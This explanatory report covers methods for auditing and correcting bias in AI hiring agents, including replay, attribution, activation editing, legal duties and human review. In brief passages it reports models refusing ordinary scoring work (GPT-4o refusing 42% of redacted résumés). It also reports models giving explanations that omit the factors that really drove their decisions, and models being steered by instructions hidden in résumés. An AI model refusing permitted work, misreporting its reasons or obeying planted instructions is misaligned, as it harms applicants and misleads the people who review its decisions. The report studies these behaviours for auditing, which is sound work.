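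If a company keeps only the evidence that its agent cites, its records will omit much of what an auditor is looking for. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from material that merely influences it. For example, a photograph could lower applicant 412's score without supporting any claim about her work. Wang and colleagues also found that few of the 71 works they reviewed reported protecting traces against later changes. A company that expects a lawsuit has a motive to alter its records, so its traces will be more convincing if nobody can edit them.

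### Privacy and retention

A full trace also collects personal information in one place. Applicant 412's trace contains her photograph, her past addresses and the names of people who live with her but did not apply. Anyone who opens it can learn what the company tried to hide from the agent.

The law can both require companies to keep traces and limit how long they keep them. California's four-year retention rule probably covers traces. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 26* sets a six-month minimum unless data-protection law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, leaving open exactly what a hiring system must log.

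A reasonable compromise is to keep the queries, fields, scores and versions in the main record, and the raw pages in a locked store that only auditors can open. Applicants' stated race and sex belong in a separate place, linked by a random number. Deleting the raw pages early would protect privacy better, but it would make a faithful replay impossible and might break California's four-year rule. Collecting less in the first place is better, for example by blocking the agent from social media so that there are no posts to store.

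A company that rents its agent should make sure its contract covers the agent's traces, including those for rejected applicants. California's final rules dropped the retention duty for firms that only sell or provide such software, according to Littler's *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*. The EU's retention duty covers only logs under the employer's control.

### Replaying one component

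Component replay tests one step at a time. The auditor holds everything fixed except the identity signal entering that step, reruns the agent from there and measures the change in the decision. Morla and colleagues define the disparity of a component c as

Δ_c = E[δ(a_g, a_g₀)]

Here a_g is the agent's decision when the component receives the signal for group g, and a_g₀ is its decision with the signal for a reference group. δ measures how much the two decisions differ, and E averages this over the profiles. For a yes-or-no decision, δ is 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. Because δ counts changes in both directions, the company should also calculate the net gap. Morla and colleagues applied the formula to whole decisions, not to separate steps.

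Suppose the freight company builds a small private search index for its invented dispatchers, including some pages about complaints and court cases. The pages the agent finds then depend on its queries. The agent shortlists 40% of the profiles when they carry names typical of group A and 32% when the same profiles carry names typical of group B, a gap of 8 percentage points.

The company then freezes the search results by giving both versions of each profile the pages the agent found under the A name, with the name on those pages changed to match the résumé. The gap falls to 3 points.

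It is tempting to conclude that the search causes 5 of the 8 points and the later steps cause 3. But the company can also do the reverse, and use the B name only for the search:

| Name used in the search | Name used in later steps | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40% |
| A | B | 37% |
| B | A | 38% |
| B | B | 32% |

The search accounts for 2 points of the disparity when the later steps use the A name, and 5 when they use the B name. Perhaps the agent overlooks a doubtful complaint under an A name but counts it under a B name. Because the effect of one step depends on the name used in the others, the separate effects need not add up to the whole disparity. Changing the name in one step at a time gives effects of 2 and 3 points, which total 5, while repairing one step at a time removes 5 and 6 points, which total 11. If the disparity is measured as a flip rate, the sum can even exceed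 100%, which is impossible for an actual flip rate.

One way to divide the 8 points is the Shapley value, which averages each step's effect over every order in which the steps could switch from A to B. The search gets (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5 points and the later steps get (3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tested this method on a simulated process that failed only if two steps both went wrong. The method assigned the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the true total of 0.91.

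The gap that would remain after a repair is more useful for choosing what to repair. Repairing only the search would leave a gap of 3 points, and repairing only the later steps would leave 2. Confirming that repairing the search cuts the gap from 8 points to 3 would take about 310 profiles if 10% of decisions change, according to the formula for matched pairs.

Each replay has to rerun the later steps, because a small difference can grow as they run. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), bias increased over successive rounds of exchange between agents running on the same model.

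### Investigating one rejection

Component replay needs many profiles, but the company can investigate a single rejection by restarting the agent from different points in the trace and seeing how often the result changes. Shah's tool does this for failures such as an agent paying a refund that it should have refused. It can also force an action, replace a tool result, edit the history or swap the model.

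Suppose the company restarts applicant 412's case 20 times from each of three steps. She reaches the top 100 in nine of the runs that restart from the search, eight from the summary and none from the final score. Restarting from the search also makes the agent write a new summary, so the new summary may explain those nine runs. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which a restart still clearly changes the result, which here is the summary.

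The agent decided to reject her at that step, but her group may have affected the decision earlier, because the summary drew on her address history. To test whether the addresses had this effect, the company has to change them and rerun the agent.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule, which counts a step as the cause if at least one of several replacements turns a failure into a success. That makes more sense for tasks with a right answer. If a borderline applicant's result changes in 10% of runs regardless of the replacement, trying five replacements would lead to a harmless step being counted as the cause 41% of the time.

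Asking a language model to read the trace and name the faulty step takes fewer resources but is unreliable. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best accuracy was about 14%, though newer models may do better.

Replays vary even when nothing is changed, so Shah reports how often one reproduces the original action under those conditions. Replays should use stand-in tools, or the agent may email the applicant again.

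### Whether the agent looks equally hard for everyone

An agent can treat groups differently before it judges anyone, by running more searches on some people, asking them for more information, or stopping sooner on others. The company can count searches, follow-up questions and steps for each group, along with the share of cases that end before any search. It should start with matched profiles, because differences among real applicants may just reflect how much their résumés already contain.

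More searching can help or hurt an applicant. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of confirming an applicant's work history. After two searches, 25% of work histories remain unconfirmed, but after five only 3% do. If each search also has a 10% chance of turning up a complaint about someone with the same name, two searches find at least one for 19% of applicants and five find at least one for 41%. The company should compare what the extra searches found as well as how many there were.

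When Morla and colleagues let Claude Haiku ask for more information about job candidates, the differences between groups were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.78), though no tool actually ran. An earlier version of their analysis showed a near-significant difference (p = 0.063), but it had a bug that kept only the last of several repeated runs.

### Why an audit of one procedure does not cover another

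Gao and Jiang found that a single call and an exchange between two agents advanced different applications. They compared the two on 600 pairs of a résumé and a job posting, constructing a strong, a borderline and a weak résumé for each of 200 postings.

In the one-call procedure, the model reads the posting and the résumé, scores the match from the employer's and the candidate's points of view, and passes the application if the average score is at least 0.75. In the two-agent procedure, one agent has only the posting and the other has only the résumé. They exchange questions and answers for up to 12 rounds. A high score on one side cannot make up for a low score on the other.

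| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs passed by one call | 33.3% | 34.0% |
| All pairs passed by two agents | 39.3% | 35.5% |
| Borderline pairs passed by one call, over three runs | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Borderline pairs passed by two agents, over three runs | 26.2% | 16.1% |
| Overlap between consistent selections | 44% | 33% |

Gao and Jiang lowered the one-call cut-off so that both procedures passed a similar number of applications. They then calculated the overlap by dividing the number of applications that both procedures passed in all three runs by the number that at least one procedure passed in all three. Repeat runs of the same procedure overlapped by 57% to 87%, but runs of different procedures overlapped by only 35% to 43%, so randomness alone doesn't explain why the procedures passed different applications.

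Using two agents made Opus more lenient on some applications and stricter on others. In the single run that covered all 600 pairs, Opus with two agents passed 24 applications that it had rejected in one call, and rejected 15 that it had passed.

Gao and Jiang then ran each procedure three more times on applications that it had passed consistently. The two-agent procedure passed 34 of the 36 applications that both procedures had selected in all three new runs, but only 11 of the 20 that it alone had selected. This drop was clear with GPT-5.5 but uncertain with Opus, which had only eight such cases. The one-call procedure again passed 29 of the 36 shared applications and 31 of the 35 that it alone had selected. Overall, the two procedures were about equally repeatable, at 80% for two agents and 85% for one call.

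The study did not measure demographic effects or control for clues such as employment gaps or a college's prestige. But when the selections differ this much, an audit of the single call doesn't apply to the exchange.

The two-agent procedure also rejected 203 applications before any model ran, because the skill lists in their résumés contained fewer than 10% of the required skills. A filter like that could itself produce a disparity, and replaying the agents' conversation would not reveal it.

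### How far to trust the agent's reasons

The agent's stated reasons can mislead reviewers who are looking for a proxy. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that didn't. An incomplete explanation is the bigger danger here, because it can leave out the proxy and give only reasons that look relevant to the job.

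In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models on hiring decisions. They changed the race or gender that real résumés suggested and added realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. They checked the models' stated reasons with keyword searches and GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender. Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender on 63 résumés, and they found no acknowledgement of either in its reasoning.

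Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such omissions systematically in seven models. They changed one feature at a time and flagged the feature if changing it significantly shifted decisions but the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, they flagged shifts towards women in five models and towards Black-sounding names in five, mostly of 3 to 5 points.

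Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and outweighed by good credit in the other. Two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, and tone could act as a proxy for national origin.

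When Arcuschin and colleagues planted hidden biases in a model, their method found 85% of them. It can still miss a proxy that appears openly in the model's output, such as a hobby associated with one group. A mention of race also doesn't prove that race affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast's output often included applicants' demographics, sometimes only to dismiss them as irrelevant to the loan.

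These models date from 2025, but Roy and colleagues found a related problem in newer ones. They tried to change decisions with unauthorised requests and with instructions hidden in résumés. In all 93 cases where the decision moved the way the attacker wanted, the justification had a new flaw. In one example, the model changed its finding from "not met" to "met" along with its decision. Its reasons then agreed with the decision but not with the résumé, so a reviewer could find the flaw only by checking the source text.

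The quality of explanations can also differ between groups even when the decisions don't. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that rejects two equally qualified candidates. It tells one which experience is missing and invites them to try again, but tells the other only that they don't meet the requirements.

Stated reasons are still useful as leads. A note that reads "probably group B" deserves immediate investigation, though the absence of such a note proves little. The company can also test a reason. If the agent says it rejected someone because they were "not available at night", a tester can change the record to show that they are available at night and rerun the case several times. If the agent still rejects them at the same rate, the stated reason was probably wrong. If changing only the suburb changes the result more often than rerunning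 the unchanged case does, the stated reason was incomplete.

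## Correcting a disparity and using human review

Once replays have shown which step causes a disparity, it makes sense to try narrow repairs first, because removing one source leaves most of the agent unchanged, while a new model changes every score. After each repair, the company should rerun the matched profiles and recalculate the selection rates, because a repair can fail or create a gap for another group. Having a recruiter check the agent's recommendations is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people tend to follow biased recommendations.

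### Removing a source or changing a criterion

Applicant 412 lost eight points because a data broker supplied her past addresses and the agent's program deducted points for each move. If the company stops buying address histories, the deduction disappears and the program's other weights stay the same. A language model that judges the whole file may still mark her down for something else, such as a run of short jobs, so the company also has to check the new scores.

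Lenders have done this kind of work for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators in US lending. The usual method was "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input at a time, retrains the model and compares the results. It is simple, but it can miss a proxy spread over many inputs. If a model can infer someone's group from 25 weak clues, it can infer it almost as well from the 24 that remain after any one is removed.

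Sometimes the criterion is a poor measure of something that does matter. The address deduction was supposed to predict reliability on night shifts, so the company could ask previous employers about attendance instead.

Changing the outcome that the score predicts has wider effects, because it can alter the weight of every criterion. One lender in the interviews compared its model's predicted default rates for each racial group with past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it didn't widen the differences. The lender was assuming that past default rates were a fair benchmark. If Black borrowers had defaulted more often because they paid higher interest, the model would pass even though its predictions reproduced the effect of that higher interest.

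### Telling the model to ignore race and sex

The easiest way for a company to correct a disparity in a model it rents is to add an instruction to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks tested four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. They used about 110 real résumés from information technology, with names changed to suggest different races and sexes. When the prompt contained little besides the résumé, the instructions kept the difference in interview rates between Black and white candidates to about 2 percentage points or less in all four open-weight models.

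They then added a real company's name, location and culture, taken from its careers page, and kept the same instructions. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed those gaps, but bias returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part in that last test, because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone.)

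The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted all phrases like "people from all backgrounds", which appears on Meta's careers page, so such phrases probably don't explain the direction of the bias.

In a newer experiment, an instruction also did little to reduce a disparity. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 60 Japanese-language résumés under men's and women's names. Résumés scored 0.16 points higher on a 10-point scale under women's names. When the researchers told the models to disregard name and gender, the difference was 0.14, a change well within chance. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

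Removing the name closed nearly the whole gap, but it was bound to, because the résumés were otherwise identical. Real résumés contain other cues, such as the descriptive phrases that affected salary estimates in the test by Keita and colleagues.

An anti-bias instruction takes almost no effort to add, so the company may as well include one. But it shouldn't treat the instruction as evidence that the agent is fair, or rely on a test of the instruction that left out the job description and company details in the real prompt.

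### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. They ran the models on invented scenarios that differed in a person's race or sex, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. After some rescaling, this gave a direction u, of length 1, along which the model's representations of the two groups differ. They then edited each activation v:

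v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If one group averages 3 and the other −1, the edit sets every position to 1 and doesn't change the rest of the activation. Karvonen and Marks applied it at every layer and every word or word fragment, for both race and sex.

With the company details still in the prompt, the edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It did little damage to the models' general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma 2, but by 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models.

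The edit also worked when the only cue to race was a college. The résumés had no names but listed an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the historically Black colleges, and editing out race reduced this preference. Since the race direction came from separate data, the models were probably using the college partly as a proxy for race.

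The method requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents Claude or GPT would have to ask the developer to apply it. Nobody appears to have published a replication on 2026 models. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt on two small models that removed only about half the bias and didn't carry over well to other prompts. The results are promising, but a company would have to repeat the whole test on its own model.

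Editing the model's activations also can't fix a proxy that works without the model's representation of race. The program that deducts points for moving runs outside the model, so applicant 412 would still lose eight points. Even if the model made the deduction, it might do so because it associates frequent moves with unreliability. Removing race from the activations would leave that association in place, and the deduction would still affect renters more.

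Editing a model's internal representation of race could still leave a group at a disadvantage if the model also rates its members as less expert for some other reason. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that shifting activations along a direction associated with expertise changed hiring decisions in every model tested.

Editing a model to correct for race could still leave a group at a disadvantage if the model also rates its members as less expert for some other reason.

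### Choosing another model

A company that can't edit its model can switch to another. The 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested ranged from a 2-point preference for white names to a 3-point preference for Black names, so switching can change the disparity. The researchers didn't measure how well the models picked candidates, so the company needs to test that separately.

Switching models helps less with biases that most models share. Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant by training it further on curated examples and feedback. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) studied how this affects hiring, using 29 models and 177 occupations. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others.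 In the ten models compared before and after post-training, the training enlarged all three effects and more than doubled the disability penalty. Using the raw models instead would not solve the problem, because they barely responded to qualifications.

An employer that edits out race and sex could therefore still have an agent that penalises disability. The agent could also penalise older applicants. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open-weight models choose between pairs of applicants. On average, post-training lowered the callback rate of applicants aged 45 or over by 3.6 percentage points relative to those aged 35 or under, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. Post-training also made the models' decisions more alike, raising the share of applicants they consistently rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%.

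### Why equally accurate versions can differ

Two versions of an agent can be right equally often but wrong about different people. A group's selection rate depends on both kinds of mistake:

selection rate = share of good candidates + (poor candidates accepted − good candidates rejected) / group size

Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and half of each group would make good dispatchers. The first version accepts 15 poor candidates and rejects 5 good ones in group A, and accepts 5 poor candidates and rejects 15 good ones in group B. It therefore selects 60 people from A and 40 from B. The second version makes 10 mistakes of each kind in each group and selects 50 people from each. Both versions make 40 mistakes and are right 80% of the time, but their impact ratios are 0.67 and 1.

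An agent that makes few mistakes leaves less room to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. If the groups really differ in their share of good candidates, a perfectly accurate agent will reproduce that difference, and no equally accurate alternative can reduce it.

Different models can be equally accurate, which computer scientists call "model multiplicity". To make use of this, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend trying different inputs, settings and ways of handling missing data, and comparing disparity as well as accuracy. They report that an independent monitor did this for the online lender Upstart and found models with smaller disparities and comparable performance. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that the search can also include different types of model, since a linear formula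 and a combination of many decision trees may be equally accurate but reach their results quite differently. For a screening agent, the company can vary the language model, the fields on the form, the weights and the instructions.

### When to stop searching

Critics of these searches object that a better alternative might always be one more attempt away. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. Suppose each new version costs c to build and test, and the company values each percentage point off the gap in selection rates at b. It can stop when

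expected reduction in the gap from one more version ≤ c / b

If each version costs $200 and reducing the gap by one point is worth $5,000, the company stops when it expects another version to reduce the gap by 0.04 points or less. It can't calculate the expected reduction exactly, so the method uses the versions already tested to calculate an upper limit that is very likely to hold.

On public credit and housing data, retraining the same kind of model soon stopped helping much. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. This limit applies only to repeating the same training procedure, so a different source or criterion could still produce a much better alternative.

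The company should also compare versions on people whose records it didn't use to design them. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show why in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, using a deliberately unrealistic rule that approves exactly the past applicants who turned out well and every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but no company could use it. The researchers argue that a court therefore has to consider whether an alternative is reasonable as well as its measured performance. They prove that finding a less discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but in some of their tests, randomly generated alternatives reduced the disparity without reducing performance.

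### Three versions of the dispatcher agent

Suppose the freight company knows how 400 past dispatchers performed on comparable shifts and sets their records aside. Three versions of the agent each classify these dispatchers as good or poor, then rank the 1,000 current applicants for 100 interviews.

| Version | Correct on past dispatchers | Interviews for A and B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
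| Current agent | 312 of 400 (78%) | 82 and 18 | 0.51 |
| No deduction for moving | 310 of 400 (77.5%) | 74 and 26 | 0.82 |
| No deduction and no credit for phone experience | 292 of 400 (73%) | 71 and 29 | 0.95 |

The company should choose the second version. Suppose it disagrees with the current agent about 30 of the past dispatchers, and is right about 14 while the current agent is right about 16. Chance could easily produce that difference. With 400 people, the second version could still be up to about 3 percentage points less accurate, so the company should keep checking as new hires start work. But the company has no good evidence that the deduction helps, and group B gets eight fewer interviews because of it.

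The third version has the best ratio, but it gets 18 more people wrong than the second. If the two disagree about 58 people, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 50 tests. Phone experience is plainly relevant to a job that involves talking to drivers all night. Measuring phone skills better, for example with a trial call, is a more promising way to reduce the remaining gap than ignoring them.

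Because there were so few interviews, the 95% interval for the ratio of 0.82 runs from 0.54 to 1.26, so the company should measure the ratio again in the next hiring round.

The law is vague about how much accuracy a company has to give up to reduce a disparity. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) collects official descriptions of a suitable alternative, which range from one that is "equally effective" to one that only serves the same purpose with a less discriminatory effect. In the interviews for *The Fair Lending Model*, some lenders accepted a 1% or 2% loss of performance, while others rejected any loss. One participant asked why lenders let a model's performance drift by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but wouldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. A company can avoid that question by deciding how much loss it will accept before it sees the results.

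Outsiders can rarely run such a comparison. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the straightforward ways to find an alternative require the trained model or much of its training data. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that the law should therefore require companies to make a reasonable search for alternatives themselves. The 1978 selection guidelines already call for employers to do this when they validate a test, but the EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines.

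### Adjusting scores by group

The company could close the remaining gap by giving everyone in group B extra points or a lower cut-off. In the US, however, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Awarding points for race would probably be disparate treatment even if a company successfully argued that its agent's ranking isn't a "test". An employer that used LinkedIn's method of re-ranking people by gender on its own shortlist would face the same problem. The housing and credit statutes don't contain this ban on adjusting test results, but they prohibit treating applicants differently by race or sex, so a landlord or lender shouldn't adjust rankings this way either.

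The company can adjust the ranking without using anyone's group membership. If two runs of the agent score the same dispatcher 4 points apart on average, a one-point lead at the cut-off means very little. The company could treat such close scores as ties and either interview everyone in the tie or draw lots. This won't necessarily narrow the gap between groups, but it stops random variation in the agent's scores from deciding who gets an interview.

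### Is choosing the fairer version itself discrimination?

Measuring selection rates by race changes nobody's score, so the dispute is mainly about what the company does with the results. The Office of Legal Counsel considers it racial discrimination to change a practice in order to alter the racial balance, even if the new practice is neutral. On that view, choosing the second version because of its ratio is disparate treatment of the people from group A who lose their interviews.

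*Race-Aware Algorithms* argues instead that builders can take race into account in many ways, not all of which discriminate against white people. The second version applies the same rule to everyone. Title VII also makes an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, and an employer can hardly recognise one without comparing disparities. The majority in *Ricci* let employers consider fairness to every race while designing a test.

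This second view seems stronger for the address deduction, because the company can justify removing it without mentioning race. Picking one of 60 nearly identical models for its ratio also applies one rule to everyone, but it is harder to defend because the racial result is the only reason for the choice. The company is safer starting with criteria that nobody has validated and leaving random retraining until last.

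Many lenders fear disparate-treatment claims, so they keep data on race away from the people who build their models and give it to a separate testing team. Builders at one firm weren't allowed to see the test results, so when a model failed, they had to change it without knowing what was wrong. Another lender lets builders run an automatic bias estimate but limits the number of runs, because 150 runs could indirectly reveal demographic information.

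These precautions reflect lenders' fears and aren't settled law. The freight company could reasonably compromise by having auditors hold the group data and report each version's overall accuracy and impact ratio to the builders. The builders would then know which changes helped without seeing any applicant's race.

### People follow biased recommendations

Many employers rely on a recruiter to catch the agent's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people catch such mistakes. Its 528 participants chose candidates for 16 occupations in 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two white men and two men from one other racial group were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable.

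Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI. Because they had to pick three people, they nearly always ended up with a majority from one group. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who mostly chose white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
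| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Always for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants chose evenly between white and other candidates when they worked alone. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices matched its bias almost exactly, and they resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI always recommended the other candidates.

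Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit-association test, a sorting task common in workplace bias training that measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test seemed to increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by up to 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

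Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and they could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate because the four main candidates were equally good. A professional recruiter might overrule an agent that recommends someone clearly worse, but has little reason to overrule it on borderline candidates, where bias matters most. The freight company's recruiter also sees only the top of the list, so can't reconsider someone the agent ranked 600th.

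### Blind review and rejected applicants

A reviewer can give an independent opinion only before seeing the agent's. The company should therefore give the reviewer the short form of facts for each applicant, without the score, the rank or the agent's summary. The forms should cover applicants both above and below the cut-off, in random order. If they covered only applicants below it, the reviewer would know that everyone in the pile had been rejected.

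Suppose a recruiter reads 60 forms chosen at random from the 900 rejected applicants, mixed with 60 from the shortlist, and decides that six (10%) of the rejected applicants deserve an interview. That suggests the agent missed about 90 good candidates, with a 95% interval from about 35 to 185. Including shortlisted forms helps measure how generous the recruiter is. If the recruiter would also interview only 10% of the shortlisted applicants, the agent's ranking is no better than chance by the recruiter's standards.

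Comparing groups takes a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 15% of group B's rejections were mistakes, compared with 5% of group A's, the recruiter would have to read about 140 forms from each group. Auditors can draw the sample using the separate demographic records, so the recruiter doesn't need to know anyone's group.

Recruiters also disagree with one another. If two of them read the same 30 forms, the company can see how much of their disagreement with the agent is ordinary human variation. The recruiters should also compare a few forms with the original applications, because a reviewer who sees only the form can't tell that the agent left out six years at a taxi firm.

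A blind review shows what recruiters think of the rejected applicants, and their opinions may be as biased as past hiring decisions. Interviewing a few of those applicants, or giving them a trial shift, provides better evidence of whether the agent was wrong.

### Appeals

An applicant can spot some errors that no reviewer would, such as a court record that belongs to someone else, but only if the company shows her the facts behind the decision and where they came from. For example, applicant 412 can't correct a finding of "some instability" unless she knows that the agent counted four moves in five years. She could then dispute the number or ask what moving has to do with the job.

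Someone who hasn't seen the original score should decide the appeal and have the power to change the result. Timing also matters, because a lender can reconsider a loan next week, but a property manager who has already let the flat can offer a rejected applicant very little. A manager could hold the flat for a day or two after sending the reasons for the rejection, at least when the decision depended on an outside record.

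If an appeal succeeds, the company should search the other traces for the same fault. An agent that confused one person with a namesake has probably done it to others who never complained.

Appeals can't replace reviewing a random sample of rejected applicants, because errors can be common even when few people appeal. New York City received hardly any complaints about hiring software, but auditors found many potential violations. People who appeal may also be more confident or better informed than those who don't.

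### When to audit again

An audit applies to the agent as it was when it was tested. A new model version can even reverse a bias, as Gao and colleagues found among OpenAI models. The company's own changes can also affect the results. Karvonen and Marks created large gaps just by adding a company description. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced names with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests. In a live system, such refusals could leave many applicants without a score.

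| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or redaction filter | Matched profiles and the test that scores follow qualifications |
| New source or tool | Component replay, and selection rates at each stage |
| New job, city or cut-off | Validation of the criteria, and selection rates for that job |
| The agent has stored many new recruiter choices | Matched profiles with its memory and without it |
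| The impact ratio falls below a preset limit | Significance test, then component replay |
| Several appeals succeed for the same reason | A search of all traces for that fault |
| A year passes without any of these | The full audit |

A vendor may change a rented model without telling its customers, so the contract should require notice. The company can also run 50 stored profiles through the agent every week and check whether the scores have shifted by more than the noise floor. Fifty profiles are too few to measure bias, but they can show that the agent has changed.

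Frequent checks produce false alarms. If the company tests its selection rates every month at the 5% significance level, an unbiased agent has a 46% chance of failing at least once a year. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.4% for each test, but the company would then take longer to detect small disparities.

While a new audit runs, the company can go back to the last version that passed, if the vendor still offers it. If not, recruiters can read the forms without the agent's scores.
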